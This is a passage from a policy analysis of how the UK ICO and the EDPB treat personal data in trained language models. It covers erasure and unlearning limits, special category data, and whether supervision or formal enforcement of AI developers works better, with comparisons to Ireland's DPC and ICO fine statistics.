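Regulators have drawn different conclusions from this kind of evidence. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a language model stores no personal data, because it holds only fragments of words and the mathematical relations between them. The EDPB held in Opinion 28/2024 that authorities must decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data qualifies only if there is an insignificant likelihood both of someone extracting personal data about people in the training set from the model and of a user obtaining such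 data through ordinary queries, intentionally or not. Authorities must consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use.

The ICO's position in 2024 was closer to the EDPB's but less developed. It said that models may embed training data in a form that allows retrieval, that this mattered particularly for models anyone can download, and that it would return to the subject. In October 2026 it made models and personal data one of its five topics. Heaton (2026) says in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, written for the Sheffield advisory firm Steelwise, that the ICO now accepts that removing a person's details from a trained model is an unsolved problem. This would not be a legal problem if models never contained such details.

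A developer that claims its model is anonymous therefore needs evidence, such as records of attempts to extract personal data and the results. In the teacher's case, the result may depend on whether her brother's post was copied. If it appeared only once in the training data, the model is unlikely to have memorised it word for word. Memorisation is more likely if other users quoted the post or if copies of the forum exist elsewhere. Someone who already knows the start of the post has the best chance of recovering the rest.

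### People's rights and the difficulty of removing one person

According to Slaughter and May's *ICO Gen AI consultation response*, the ICO asked developers in the 2024 consultation how they let people exercise their rights, and received no verifiable evidence of practical measures. It concluded that many developers and deployers probably could not respond effectively to requests. It called for privacy by design, with developers planning from the outset how to meet requests about both the training data and the trained model. In October 2026 it obtained promises of better ways to exercise these rights.

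Access is the simplest case. The developer can search its training set for the teacher's name, but it may find hundreds of people with the same name and have no way to tell which of them is asking. Under Article 11 of the UK GDPR, a controller that cannot identify someone in its data does not have to collect more information just to answer a request, and several rights, including access and erasure, do not apply unless the person supplies enough detail to be identified. Several developers invoked Article 11 in the consultation. The ICO replied that they must first show that they cannot identify the person, which gives the teacher a chance to send a link to the post.

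Article 11 suspends the rights in Articles 15 to 20 but not the right to object in Article 21, so a developer cannot rely on it to dismiss an objection. The EDPB suggests going further, with an opt-out list on which people can identify themselves before any data is collected and a right to object that does not depend on their particular situation. The teacher could register her name and the forum's address, and the developer could remove matching passages from every later training set.

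That still leaves the models it has already trained. The developer has four options, and each has a serious defect.

The most reliable method is to delete the post and retrain the model from the beginning, which guarantees that the new model has never processed the post. For the largest models, this takes months and costs tens of millions of pounds or more, so no developer would do it for each request. A developer could collect requests and apply them all when training the next model, but the old one would remain in use until then, and people who had downloaded it could keep it indefinitely.

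Another option is machine unlearning, which adjusts the existing model so that it behaves as if it had never seen the post. The developer continues training the model to lower the probability of the unwanted text while trying to preserve everything else. This is difficult because the adjustments for one post are mixed with those for everything else the model learned, and nobody can identify the parameters that hold it. A small change may only hide the information, and a large one damages the model's other abilities.

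Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*. Models that had undergone unlearning by methods designed to preserve general performance retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to have lost. After quantisation, which stores each parameter less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper hardware, the figure rose to 83%. Unlearning had changed the parameters so little that rounding reversed most of it. Quantisation is a routine step before release, so a developer could pass a deletion test in the laboratory and then undo the deletion when preparing the model for customers.

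The developer could instead use an output filter, which checks each answer and blocks any that links the teacher to epilepsy. This is cheap and quick, but the information stays in the model, and a filter on the developer's servers does not check answers from downloaded copies of the model. The developer must also keep a record of the teacher and her condition to know what to block.

Finally, it can leave the current model unchanged and promise to leave her out of the next one. Even this can increase other people's exposure. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training* (2025), Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues found that removing some people's details from the training data could lead models to memorise other people's details that had previously been safe.

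The EDPB takes the same practical position as the ICO. It says developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model with current techniques. It expects them to rely on output filters and similar restrictions until unlearning methods can guarantee deletion, and then to adopt those methods. Neither regulator has demanded that a developer retrain a model for one person. The teacher can expect removal from future training data and a filter on the current product, which is less than the erasure the law appears to offer her.

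### Special category data

The law fits AI development worst in its rules on special category data. The ICO stated in 2024 that these rules apply even when a developer collects such data incidentally and has no interest in it. Filtering cannot solve the problem, and developers need an Article 9 condition as well as a lawful basis under Article 6.

The conditions that a developer might try each fail for general training:

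- Explicit consent requires contact with the person.
- A developer may use data that the person has "manifestly made public". This could cover someone who writes openly about her own illness, but the teacher did not write the post. A developer cannot reliably separate the two kinds of post across the whole web.
- Research can qualify, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 confirms that scientific research may be commercial. The processing must also be in the public interest, and training a product for sale is hard to present as research from start to finish.
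- Substantial public interest applies only to purposes that UK legislation lists, such as preventing unlawful acts or safeguarding children. The list does not include developing AI models.

The remaining conditions cover areas such as employment, medical treatment and legal claims. On a strict reading, a developer that trains on one sentence about the teacher's epilepsy breaks Article 9, however good its filters were.

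#### The EDPB's route

The EDPB proposes a way round this, based on *GC and Others*, a 2019 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. Four people had asked Google to stop showing links to pages with sensitive information about them when someone searched for their names. The court held that Article 9's prohibition applied to search engines, but only within the operator's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", because no search engine could have operated lawfully if the prohibition had applied from the moment it indexed a page. In practice, this meant that the prohibition applied when someone asked for a link to be removed and the operator checked the request.

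The EDPB considers that the same reasoning can help a developer that meets four conditions:

1. The processing has relevant similarities with that of a search engine.
2. The developer collects special category data only incidentally and as a residue, with no intention of using it.
3. It is difficult or impossible to assess whether and how far the data set includes such data, and so to prevent its collection.
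4. The developer takes the measures within its power to prevent the dissemination of the data.

The fourth condition involves the most work. Before collection, the developer must define precise criteria and filter out sensitive material. Afterwards, it must delete any it finds, including on request if the person plausibly indicates that the data is sensitive. It must test the model against attempts to extract such data, filter the outputs and monitor them after release. It must keep these measures up to date as techniques improve and be able to prove that they work. The EDPB insists that this is a case-by-case analysis and not a general exemption from Article 9.

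Under this approach, a developer that seriously tried to exclude health information would not break Article 9 merely by missing the brother's post. Once the teacher complained, the developer would have to delete the post from the data set and prevent the model from revealing her condition.

#### Why the ICO's position differs

The first condition is the weak point. Search engines and developers both crawl the web without knowing in advance what each page contains, and both would have to close if the law required perfect knowledge. Some developers made this comparison to the ICO in 2024, but it told them not to assume that the search engine cases applied to generative AI. It said that a search engine indexes and ranks information so that people can find it, whereas a generative model combines information to produce something new. The ICO also pointed to a difference in remedies. Google can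 remove a link so that a search for a person's name no longer leads to the page, but developers have no equally effective way to remove someone from a trained model.

The second objection is stronger. The court could postpone the prohibition until someone made a request because a request led to a complete remedy within the search engine. With a model, the remedy is a filter, and the information may still be in the model. The EDPB responds by demanding more measures before and during training. These reduce the amount of sensitive data, but they don't give the teacher the complete remedy she would get from a successful request to Google.

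The judgment remains relevant in the UK, where courts can still draw on EU cases decided before the end of 2020. A developer could therefore put the argument to a tribunal even if the ICO rejected it. The outcome would be uncertain, since no UK court has had to decide whether a model resembles a search engine.

Jameson calls special category data "a known problem without a solution". The ICO has neither supplied a condition that covers general training nor told developers to stop. It expects safeguards to improve, and Apple has promised to document its exclusion filters, which together indicate that the ICO wants developers to reduce the amount of sensitive data and explain how they do it. These demands are sensible, but meeting them does not satisfy Article 9 as written.

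### What the ICO has told the government

The technical challenges that the ICO acknowledged in October concern both the principle of data protection by design and the rest of UK data protection law. Privacy Laws & Business quotes the ICO as saying that it was "proactively raising these boundaries of the law with Government". The ICO also said that addressing them would take continuing collaboration between industry, regulators and ministers. It also expects privacy-enhancing technologies and other safeguards to mature, so that developers can protect people better without making their models less useful.

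The wording attributes some of the difficulty to the law as well as to the companies' conduct. That is fair for Article 9, where even a developer with excellent filters has no obvious lawful route. It is less convincing for transparency, because no technical obstacle prevents a company from publishing its purposes or the domains it has scraped, and both regulators have described what an adequate notice would contain. For erasure there is a technical obstacle, but developers partly created it by choosing to train on personal data before anyone knew how to remove it.

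In its statement, the ICO asks ministers to engage with the problem but does not propose a particular amendment. Ministers could deal with Article 9 without a new Act, because section 10 of the Data Protection Act 2018 lets them add conditions for special category data by regulations, subject to Parliament's approval. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a condition to the EU's version of Article 9 for sensitive data that remains in an AI system or model despite measures to avoid it. Developers would have to remove such data when they found it or, if removal took disproportionate effort, prevent it from appearing in outputs.

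A similar UK condition would make it lawful to process the brother's post if the developer had filtered properly and acted on the teacher's complaint. It would also end her strongest legal argument, that nobody had a right to train on the sentence. Much would depend on details such as whether the developer had to prove that its filters worked and who decided when removal was disproportionate. Until ministers act, a developer can do everything the ICO has asked and still be unable to name the condition that allowed it to process that sentence.

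## The case for supervising before enforcing

In theory, the ICO could read Article 9 strictly and order all ten developers to stop training on scraped data. It has instead chosen to get as much protection as current techniques allow while ministers consider the law. The ICO calls its approach "pragmatic, evidence-based and proportionate", Poireault reports. It reserves intervention for companies that expose people to avoidable harm or lack adequate safeguards. Several arguments support this position, some much better than others.

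### Speed

Supervision can take only days or weeks to stop a company from using data. In 2024 LinkedIn stopped using data within days of press reports about its default setting, and Meta did so within weeks of notifying its users. The ICO did not have to prove a breach first, as it would for an enforcement notice, and it issued no order that either company could delay by appealing.

Formal cases against large technology companies often take years. In September 2021, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) opened an inquiry into TikTok's transfers of European users' data to China, and it fined the company €530 million in May 2025. Part of the dispute was still in court in June 2026, when the law firm McCann FitzGerald published *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026). The case was not about AI, but a similar timetable would be a problem in AI cases because a developer can release several generations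 of models in five years. A ruling on one model's training data might come after the company had withdrawn the model.

The ICO's programme took at most 21 months to obtain changes or promises from ten companies. Comparing this with the TikTok case unfairly favours supervision, because the programme's period ends with a promise, while the TikTok period has to include litigation. A fairer measure would be the time from the regulator's first question to an actual change in practice, but this is unknown for most of the ten. The 2024 episodes are better evidence of speed because both companies did stop. They later went ahead with an opt-out, so the ICO's quick gains were a pause and better terms for users.

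### Ten companies at once

A formal case normally concerns one company, so covering the same developers through enforcement would have required ten investigations, each with its own evidence and right of appeal. Under supervision, the ICO could make the same basic demands of every developer. Poireault lists these as a lawful basis, meaningful transparency, a way for people to exercise their rights, and safeguards that materially reduce risk.

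Dealing with competitors together also makes it easier for each of them to agree. A developer that publishes a list of the sites it scraped reveals its data sources to rivals and may help copyright owners sue it. It has less reason to resist if the other nine must disclose as much. This advantage depends on the ICO asking all ten for similar things and on each company believing that it has. The changes reported at Anthropic and Apple are too different to show whether the ICO has done so.

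Supervision's reach is especially valuable with companies that are hard to compel. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, after the Chinese company replied that EU law did not apply to it. The ICO persuaded the same company to make or promise changes. Since an order is hard to enforce against a business with no office or assets in the country, even a modest promise may be useful. But press reports of the October announcement do not describe what DeepSeek agreed to do, so the ICO may have obtained very little.

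In January 2026, the ICO's *We're influencing change to AI products and services* credited the regulator's engagement for changes to generative AI products from Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta. It estimated that 18 million people in the UK use AI and said that they would benefit. But that figure includes people who use only a rival's chatbot and gain nothing from a change at LinkedIn. It also leaves out people like the teacher in Leeds, who may never use AI but would benefit if developers filtered health information more carefully.

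### Access to documents and to plans

Developers hold almost all the evidence about how they handle training data. The ICO can demand it with an information notice, but it has to know what to ask for, and the developer's lawyers will check that the reply goes no further than the question. In a supervision meeting, an engineer might explain that a filter detects telephone numbers but not a sentence about someone's epilepsy. The ICO could then ask how many such sentences get through.

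There is some evidence that supervision works better than asking the industry general questions. In the 2024 consultation, developers gave the ICO no verifiable evidence of practical measures for honouring people's rights. Under supervision, the ICO learned enough about Apple's safeguards to get the company to promise specific additions to its legitimate interests assessment (LIA), a document that companies do not have to publish.

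Compulsory powers can support this kind of contact, since a company is more likely to hand over a document voluntarily if it knows the regulator could demand it. *UK data watchdog to use new powers* (Hersey, 2026) reported a senior official's view that the powers to require technical reports and summon witnesses would help the ICO regulate AI companies. At the same time, the ICO was emphasising collaboration with developers so that they would build privacy into their products before release.

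Early contact between the ICO and developers matters more for AI than for most products. Removing a person's post from a data set before training is easy once someone has found it, but no reliable method removes it from the finished model. The ICO can issue an enforcement notice only for a past or continuing failure, so it can't issue one while a product is still being planned. It can warn a company that planned processing is likely to break the law, but only if it knows about the plan, and companies usually keep unreleased models secret.

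This is the best argument for supervising AI developers in particular, but it applies mainly to future models. By the time the ICO set up its programme in 2025, most of the ten had already released models trained on scraped data, so early advice could no longer help the people whose information those models had memorised.

### Fairness where the law is unclear

Punishing a company is hard to justify if the regulator has not yet worked out what the law requires. Mondaq identified several grey areas that remained after the ICO's 2024 consultation, including the use of special category data, when a developer and its customer become joint controllers, and how much developers must tell people whose data came from third parties. If the ICO had fined a developer over one of these points in 2025, the company could have replied that the regulator was still forming its view.

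Article 9 also makes enforcement difficult. If no Article 9 condition covers general training, better filters do not fix the breach, and the obvious order would be to stop training. That would treat a developer that filters carefully the same as one that does not filter at all. The ICO could instead order better filters under the separate duty of data protection by design, but it would then have to defend a particular technical standard on appeal while the techniques were still changing. Under supervision, it can press every developer to filter better without claiming that this makes the training lawful.

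The fairness argument does not cover everything the ICO found. The law already required companies to explain how they used people's data and to deal with objections, and in 2024 the ICO found serious failings in both. The argument is also weaker now that the ICO has published its positions on the disputed questions. A developer can still contest those positions, but it can no longer say that it did not know them.

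### Penalties in reserve and the theory of responsive regulation

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the American legal scholar Ian Ayres and the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite set out the main theoretical case for starting with persuasion. They argued that companies break rules for different reasons and that motives conflict even within one company. Some managers want to obey the law, some weigh the cost of compliance against the likely penalty, and some are incompetent. A regulator that punishes everyone from the start loses the goodwill of managers who want to obey and gives them a reason to hide problems, but managers who weigh cost against penalty will exploit a regulator that only ever persuades.

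Ayres and Braithwaite's solution is to let the company's conduct determine the response. The regulator begins by cooperating, becomes tougher if the company does not cooperate, and relaxes again if it reforms. This resembles "tit for tat", a successful strategy in game theory for two parties who deal with each other repeatedly. Ayres and Braithwaite drew the responses as a pyramid. Persuasion forms the wide base, where the regulator settles most cases. The next levels are warning letters, civil penalties and criminal penalties, followed by suspension of the company's licence and, at the top, its loss. Much of the effect of the severe sanctions comes from the threat of them, which gives companies a reason to settle at the base.

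The ICO's powers range from compulsory questions to large fines and could form such a pyramid. Having enough intermediate sanctions matters more than following Ayres and Braithwaite's order. A regulator that can only ban products will hesitate to do so over a poor privacy notice, and companies will know this. The interview notices and approved-person reports that the ICO gained in February 2026 make the approach more workable because they let it increase the pressure on a developer without shutting down a product.

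The theory depends on companies believing that the regulator will escalate. An invented example illustrates how much credibility it needs. Suppose that better filters would cost a developer £20 million, and that formal action would cost it £200 million in fines, legal fees and lost business. If only money matters, the developer will keep its promise to install the filters when it thinks the probability of formal action is above:

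£20 million ÷ £200 million = 10%

But the ICO cannot act on a broken promise that it does not notice. If it notices half of them, it must take action in at least this share of the cases it notices:

10% ÷ 50% = 20%

Real companies also care about their reputation and their relationship with the regulator, which lowers the figure. Even so, a high maximum fine is not enough, because a developer that thinks the ICO will miss most broken promises, or forgive those it finds, has little financial reason to keep an expensive promise.

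The ICO's record so far gives companies a mixed signal. Its formal investigations of X.AI and X Internet Unlimited Company, which is part of the same group, are an escalation against a well-known developer. According to Poireault, the investigations concern how the companies processed personal data in relation to Grok, and the system's potential to produce harmful sexualised images and video. They show that the ICO will act on a visible and shocking harm, but they are weaker evidence of what it would do if a developer quietly failed to update its legitimate interests assessment.

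More predictable rules on escalation could make the ICO's threats of formal action more believable. Slaughter and May's *ICO updates on plans for supporting economic growth* reports that the ICO consulted on its enforcement procedures in October 2025 and plans to publish updated guidance. That guidance could tell companies how long they have to fix a problem and what happens if they don't.

Ayres and Braithwaite set another condition, which the ICO's programme does not obviously meet. They worried that a regulator in long and friendly contact with an industry would come to share its outlook, a problem known as regulatory capture. To prevent this, they proposed giving public interest groups access to the same information as the regulator, a seat in the negotiations and the power to take legal action themselves. The ICO has consulted publicly on AI, but it supervises developers in private,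 so a privacy group that has not seen what Apple or DeepSeek promised cannot tell the ICO that the company is failing to deliver it.

### Ireland's experience of supervising AI

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) has supervised AI for longer than the ICO and on a larger scale. It is the lead EU regulator for many technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. On 25 September 2026, the Data Protection Commission (2026) announced a report on this work, two weeks before the ICO announced its own results. The report, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (Data Protection Commission, 2026), covers 2021 to 2025 and draws on the experience of a unit that supervises multinational technology companies.

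The DPC defines supervision as monitoring, consulting and supervising compliance outside tools such as complaints and inquiries. It describes its model as voluntary and compares it to a regulatory sandbox, in which companies develop products under a regulator's guidance. The DPC aims to influence a product's design before any processing starts, so that the company identifies serious risks before launching in Europe.

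Linkomies, in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*, gives an idea of the scale. Between 2021 and 2025, the DPC dealt with companies over about 180 AI products and services. By May 2026, AI accounted for 25% of its engagement with controllers, and generative AI for 79% of that share:

25% × 79% ≈ 20%

About a fifth of the DPC's contact with controllers was about generative AI. In 2025 it carried out 1,222 supervision engagements on all subjects, 498 of them concerning multinational technology companies, according to Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report*.

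The DPC's observations on AI cover transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation (using no more data than necessary), children and automated decision-making. The first three overlap with the ICO's work on foundation models. Both regulators deal with many of the same companies, so a developer that improves its objection process for one may be able to use the same process for the other.

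When the supervision unit finds a problem, it makes recommendations, which can lead to changes without a formal decision, as its dealings with Meta show. Slaughter and May's *To enforce or not* cites the DPC's announcement in May 2025 that it had been working intensively with leading technology firms on language model training, including Meta's plan to use public posts. By then Meta had simplified its objection form, given users longer notice and added measures to filter its data and outputs. The DPC also required Meta to report that October on how well its safeguards worked. Meta did not begin training on EU users' posts until 11 months after the DPC had obtained a pause.

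If a company does not cooperate, the DPC can open a statutory inquiry, which may end in a fine or a ban, or apply to the High Court in an urgent case. In August 2024 it went to court over X's use of Europeans' posts to train Grok. William Fry's *Firm but Fair* describes how the case ended in undertakings from X. The case supports the argument for keeping penalties in reserve, because companies in later talks knew that the DPC would go to court. It also weakens the argument that formal action is always slow, since X agreed within days to suspend the disputed use.

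The DPC also has a stronger record of large fines than the ICO. McCann FitzGerald puts the DPC's total since May 2018 at €4.04 billion. Almost all of the €530.77 million it imposed in 2025 came from the TikTok case. The ICO's largest recent fine, against Reddit, is tiny by comparison. Success in Ireland would therefore not establish that the same method works in the UK, where companies have less reason to fear enforcement after supervision.

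The DPC says it has secured significant improvements in compliance and expects more cases involving AI agents (Woollacott, 2026, *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*). But this is the regulator's own account, and it has an interest in presenting its work well. Its *Global Awards Entry Form 2025* (Data Protection Commission, 2025) put the strategy forward for an international award and credits the "engagement driven strategy" with facilitating responsible innovation. The number of products the DPC has discussed measures only its activity. To measure the benefit, someone outside the DPC would have to compare those products with similar ones it had not supervised.

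The Data Protection Commission (DPC) still works this way. In its *DPC statement on AI agents* (4 December 2026), it said it had spent recent weeks in talks with several global technology companies about agents, other personalised tools and related model training.

### Growth, innovation and industry support

The ICO's approach also fits what the government has asked of it. In January 2025 the ICO made five commitments to support economic growth, and a year later it reported its progress to the Prime Minister, the Chancellor and the Business Secretary (ICO, 2026). One was to produce a single set of rules for developing and using AI, which is to become a statutory code of practice. The others concerned training for small businesses, a scheme for testing new ideas under relaxed rules, online advertising and international data transfers. None committed the ICO to supervise developers or to avoid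 enforcement against them.

In the letter, the ICO tells ministers that its principles include clarity about what the law allows, less friction for business and public trust. It estimates that it has generated about £233 million of economic value for UK businesses over five years. That estimate covers its work with businesses generally, so it is not evidence that supervising AI developers is beneficial. The ICO also predicts that the code will make the UK "the destination of choice" for AI developers who want to test ideas before entering the European market. That ambition gives it a reason to avoid a reputation for severity, although clear rules could attract developers just as well as lenient ones.

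In its May reply to ministers on safe AI-powered innovation, the ICO presented its work as a way to give consumers trust in AI and businesses more certainty about the law. Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO updates AI plans for 2026/27* lists more practical measures that the ICO promised: a guide to help the public make informed decisions about how online AI tools use their data, a resource for small firms and public bodies buying ready-made AI services, and simpler innovation services for companies. A regulator can offer this help whether it supervises developers or fines them.

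The ICO's legal duties are a better reason than ministers' letters for it to consider the effects on industry. It must have regard to innovation and competition, and an older duty requires it to consider economic growth. A ban on training that removed popular AI services from the UK would greatly affect all three.

But the same part of the 2025 Act requires the ICO to consider that children merit specific protection, and the ICO's principal objective is to secure an appropriate level of protection for personal data and promote public trust. The ICO told ministers that the Act had "strengthened our role in further promoting innovation and competition". That is slightly stronger than the wording of the duty, which is to have regard to these aims when carrying out its functions. Supervision is consistent with the Act if it protects people at least adequately, so an argument from growth alone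 would not be enough.

Industry has publicly supported the approach, though most of the clear statements date from 2024. Both techUK and Meta welcomed the ICO's handling of Meta's plan. Companies also seek out this kind of contact, and Arthur Cox reports that they initiated 43% of the DPC's supervision engagements. Businesses prefer advice to fines, so their approval is weak evidence that people are better protected. It does support the narrower claim that companies will bring plans to a regulator they expect to discuss them. They do not always like the result, and Meta called its 2024 pause in the EU "a step backwards for European innovation".

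## The case for enforcing first

Direct criticism of the October 2026 announcement is scarce. The ICO published so little about individual companies that critics have few details to dispute. Open Rights Group, a digital rights campaign that complained to the ICO about Meta's AI training in 2024, does not appear to have responded. The case for enforcing first therefore comes from older criticism, some of it about AI and some about the ICO's general record.

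delli Santi (2024), in *The ICO is leaving an AI enforcement gap in the UK*, set out Open Rights Group's view of the AI cases. The group had asked the ICO in July 2024 for a binding order against Meta because the company's pause was voluntary and nothing prevented it from resuming. Meta announced in September that it would go ahead. Twelve days later the ICO (2024) replied that it had noted the complaint "to inform our work in this area". Delli Santi wrote that the regulator risked "merely managing stakeholders". He contrasted the UK with the EU, where Meta's plan was still on hold, but that contrast has weakened since Meta began training on EU users' posts in May 2025.

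The general criticism has more supporters. In Open Rights Group's letter *Information Commissioner's performance* (November 2025), more than 70 organisations and individuals asked the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee for an inquiry into a "collapse in enforcement activity". They included the campaign groups Foxglove and 5Rights and many law professors. They wrote because the ICO had decided not to formally investigate the Ministry of Defence over a leak of data about almost 19,000 Afghans who had applied to move to the UK. The letter is not about AI, but its signatories object to the same preference for engagement over binding orders.

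### The enforcement record

One signatory, the Cambridge law professor David Erdos, had already compared two years of the regulator's figures in *The UK Information Commissioner's Annual Report 2024/25* (2025), the source for the first two columns below. The third column draws on *Objective 1*, a chapter of the ICO's latest annual report, and *The ICO at a turning point*, an analysis by Bishop, Llewellyn and other lawyers at Stephenson Harwood. A dash means that Erdos gives no figure.

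| | 2023/24 | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR fines | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Total value of those fines | £13m | £3.8m | £32.4m |
| UK GDPR enforcement notices | – | 0 | 2 |
| Reprimands | 31 | 9 | 7 |
| Fines under e-privacy rules, mostly for nuisance marketing | 26 | 9 | 10 |
| Data breach reports that led to an investigation | 6% | 3% | 2% |
| Complaints answered within 90 days | 85% | 30% | 27% |

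The critics wrote after the low point of 2024/25, when the ICO also opened only 43 UK GDPR investigations, down from 285. Fines have since risen sharply, but two cases account for most of the increase:

(£14.47 million + £14 million) ÷ £32.4 million ≈ 88%

Reddit received the larger fine, and the outsourcing company Capita received the other after a cyber attack. The ICO also fined the genetic testing company 23andMe £2.31 million, the password manager LastPass £1.23 million and the law firm DPP £60,000 for poor security. It fined Police Scotland £66,000 for extracting all the data from the phone of a person who had reported a crime, and the charity Birthlink £18,000 for destroying adoption records. None of the eight fines concerned training an AI model.

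The eighth fine, £247,590 for MediaLab, concerned children's data but is also relevant to AI. MediaLab's image-sharing site Imgur did not check users' ages at all, and Reddit had no robust check. The ICO found that neither company had a lawful basis for using the data of children under 13. It was willing to fine companies over lawful basis, which is also the central question in AI training. The law is clearer for children, though. An online service that relies on consent needs a parent's consent for a child under 13, whereas a developer that relies on legitimate interests can argue about how those interests weigh against the rights of the people whose data it uses.

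These cases also illustrate the main practical objection to enforcing first, which is that companies can contest fines for years. MLex's *UK regulator issued nearly £34m in data protection fines in 2025-2026* (2026) reported that £18.3 million of the year's fines was still under appeal. Capita had agreed not to appeal, so that sum must include Reddit's fine. TikTok was still contesting a £12.7 million fine from April 2023 at a hearing in May 2026.

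Erdos compares the UK's two fines in 2024/25 with more than 200 each in Germany and Spain. The ICO issued so few even though it has about 1,000 staff and is probably the best-resourced data protection authority in the world. Counting fines gives a small fine on a shop the same weight as a large one on a multinational, so it exaggerates the difference in severity. The count is better evidence of how likely an ordinary company is to face any penalty.

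Lawyers who advise companies have noticed how low that likelihood is. Bishop and colleagues see the larger fines as proof that the ICO "can bite". But they also write that organisations may take "a degree of comfort" from its handling of breach reports, 91% of which it closed with informal advice, and that slow handling of complaints gives a company more time to put things right. Because these advisers are neutral, their comments support the critics' claim that companies take the ICO's restraint into account.

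### Reprimands in place of fines for public bodies

A fine on a hospital takes money from patient care and sends it to the Treasury. In June 2022 John Edwards, then Commissioner, began a two-year trial in which the ICO would normally reprimand public bodies and fine them only for the most serious breaches. In *Statement on the public sector approach*, Edwards (2024) said he had wanted his office to join conversations early "instead of being on the outside looking in".

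The ICO's economists assessed the trial in its *Post-implementation review* (2024). The ICO had issued 60 reprimands to public bodies, up from 39 in the previous two years. It fined four bodies a total of £1.2 million, but the economists estimated that fines could have reached £23.2 million without the policy. The Department for Education benefited most, receiving a reprimand instead of a proposed fine of £10.03 million after a third party used its database of learning records for commercial purposes.

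The results were mixed. The ICO had concentrated on central government, where nearly half of the data protection officers surveyed reported new or improved processes. Several said senior managers feared the publicity of a reprimand. But only 22 officers responded. Eight thought the ICO's greater engagement had improved compliance, and another eight saw no change.

Officers in local government, health and policing were more critical. Several found it harder to get money or attention for data protection because their managers thought the ICO was unlikely to take serious action. One health trust said the policy had done "more harm than good". Even an official who valued reprimands found it helpful that the ICO had fined some bodies, because this showed that a fine was still possible.

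The critics use the review less carefully in their letter. They point out that reported breaches rose by 11% on average after the policy began, and they see a strong correlation between weak enforcement and breaches. But the economists had warned that they could not attribute trends in breach reports or complaints to the policy. Reports can also rise because organisations get better at noticing breaches, so the 11% rise is poor evidence that leniency caused harm.

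The ICO has kept its policy of fining public bodies only in the worst cases, such as Police Scotland's. The original justification does not extend to AI developers, since fining a company like Amazon would not take money from public services. But the health and police officers' warning that managers give privacy less attention when they do not expect a fine may well apply. Managers at a company competing to release the next model could easily do the same.

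### Promising to obey the law

*UK ICO gets 10 leading AI developers to commit* (Burt, 2026) described the October result as a commitment "to abide by data protection laws", which the developers already had to do. If a company had to promise to explain its use of people's data, it had probably been failing to do so, and the ICO imposed no consequence for that failure.

Erdos argues that the law calls for stronger enforcement. Under a recital (an explanatory passage) in the UK GDPR, regulators should impose fines for infringements, though they may issue a reprimand instead for minor ones. He also cites a 2020 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice held that authorities must ensure the GDPR is "fully enforced".

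There is a good legal reply, because recitals help courts interpret the law but do not create duties by themselves, and Article 83 lists factors for a regulator to weigh when it decides whether to fine. In the *Land Hessen* case of September 2024, the same court held that an authority need not use a corrective power against every breach, for example if the company has already ended the breach and prevented a repeat. UK courts may consider that judgment but do not have to follow it, and it helps the ICO less where a developer has only promised a change.

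A second reply is that making a commitment does not amount to admitting a breach, since some promises, such as Apple's, may go beyond what the law clearly requires. Fining developers over special category data would punish them for lacking a legal condition that the regulator itself cannot identify.

Neither point explains why the ICO has not responded formally on transparency and objections. The duties in these areas have applied since 2018, and the ICO found serious failings in 2024. It could have issued a reprimand, as it did to the Post Office for mistakenly publishing one document. Its best defence is that a developer would contest the finding of infringement and the dispute would delay improvement. This is a reason to try supervision first, but it only weakly supports never recording a breach.

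### No remedy for the people in the data

A company can appeal against an ICO order, but a person whose complaint the ICO rejects has far fewer options. Under section 166 of the Data Protection Act 2018, she can ask a tribunal to make the ICO progress her complaint, but not to decide whether the ICO's answer was wrong. Delli Santi wants Parliament to let the tribunal examine the answer as well, because the imbalance gives the ICO an incentive to avoid companies that can afford long appeals.

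According to Open Rights Group's *ICO's failure to enforce is putting the public at risk*, the ICO closed multiple complaints about Meta's AI training. Good Law Project, which brings public interest cases, has joined the group in a legal challenge to how the ICO handles complaints more generally. Part of the problem is the volume of complaints, since the ICO received 76,743 about data protection in 2025/26, almost twice as many as a year earlier.

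A strong counterargument is that a fine would not compensate anyone either, because the money goes to the government. A better filter obtained through supervision would protect the teacher in Leeds in future models, even if she never learned that a developer had her brother's post.

Supervision does not help a person with a developer's past use of her post. She can sue, but she would have to prove the breach herself, and the developer holds nearly all the evidence. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the UK Supreme Court also made it very difficult to bring one claim for millions of people without proving what each of them suffered. A published finding that the developer had broken the law would help her considerably, and an enforcement notice could stop the developer from using the data, but supervision has given her neither.

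### Negotiation in private

Open Rights Group had a formal complaint before the ICO but heard about Meta's revised plan at the same time as everyone else. Delli Santi argues that the ICO, by neither approving the plan nor acting against it, avoided the risk of provoking an appeal and of publishing an interpretation of legitimate interests that might have conflicted with the EU's. He thinks this left a grey area that favours companies willing to push the limits.

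The ICO has since answered part of this objection by naming the ten developers and publishing its position on disputed points of law. Supervision also depends on developers being frank, which confidentiality encourages. Formal investigations, too, are largely private until the regulator reaches a decision.

A formal case normally ends with a document that sets out the facts and reasons, which others can criticise or use, whereas the ICO's supervision ended with a summary of ten companies' changes. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 only partly addresses this. It requires the regulator to publish a yearly account of its regulatory action, including the nature of its investigations, how long they took and the powers it used, according to the government's *Data (Use and Access) Act factsheet*. A programme that involves no investigation and no statutory power could easily receive little space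 in that account. The ICO could publish each company's commitments with trade secrets removed, and confidentiality is a weak reason to withhold promises about public privacy notices.

### Companies that complied early

Delli Santi also makes an economic argument. Training data is scarce and valuable, and some companies pay to license it. A regulator that lets large platforms use their users' posts without consent gives those platforms an advantage over smaller companies and over any company that asks for consent first.

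An invented example shows the scale such an advantage could have. One developer pays £30 million to license text from publishers that told their contributors about AI training. Its rival scrapes similar text for £2 million, and after two years of supervision spends £1 million on a clearer privacy notice and an objection form:

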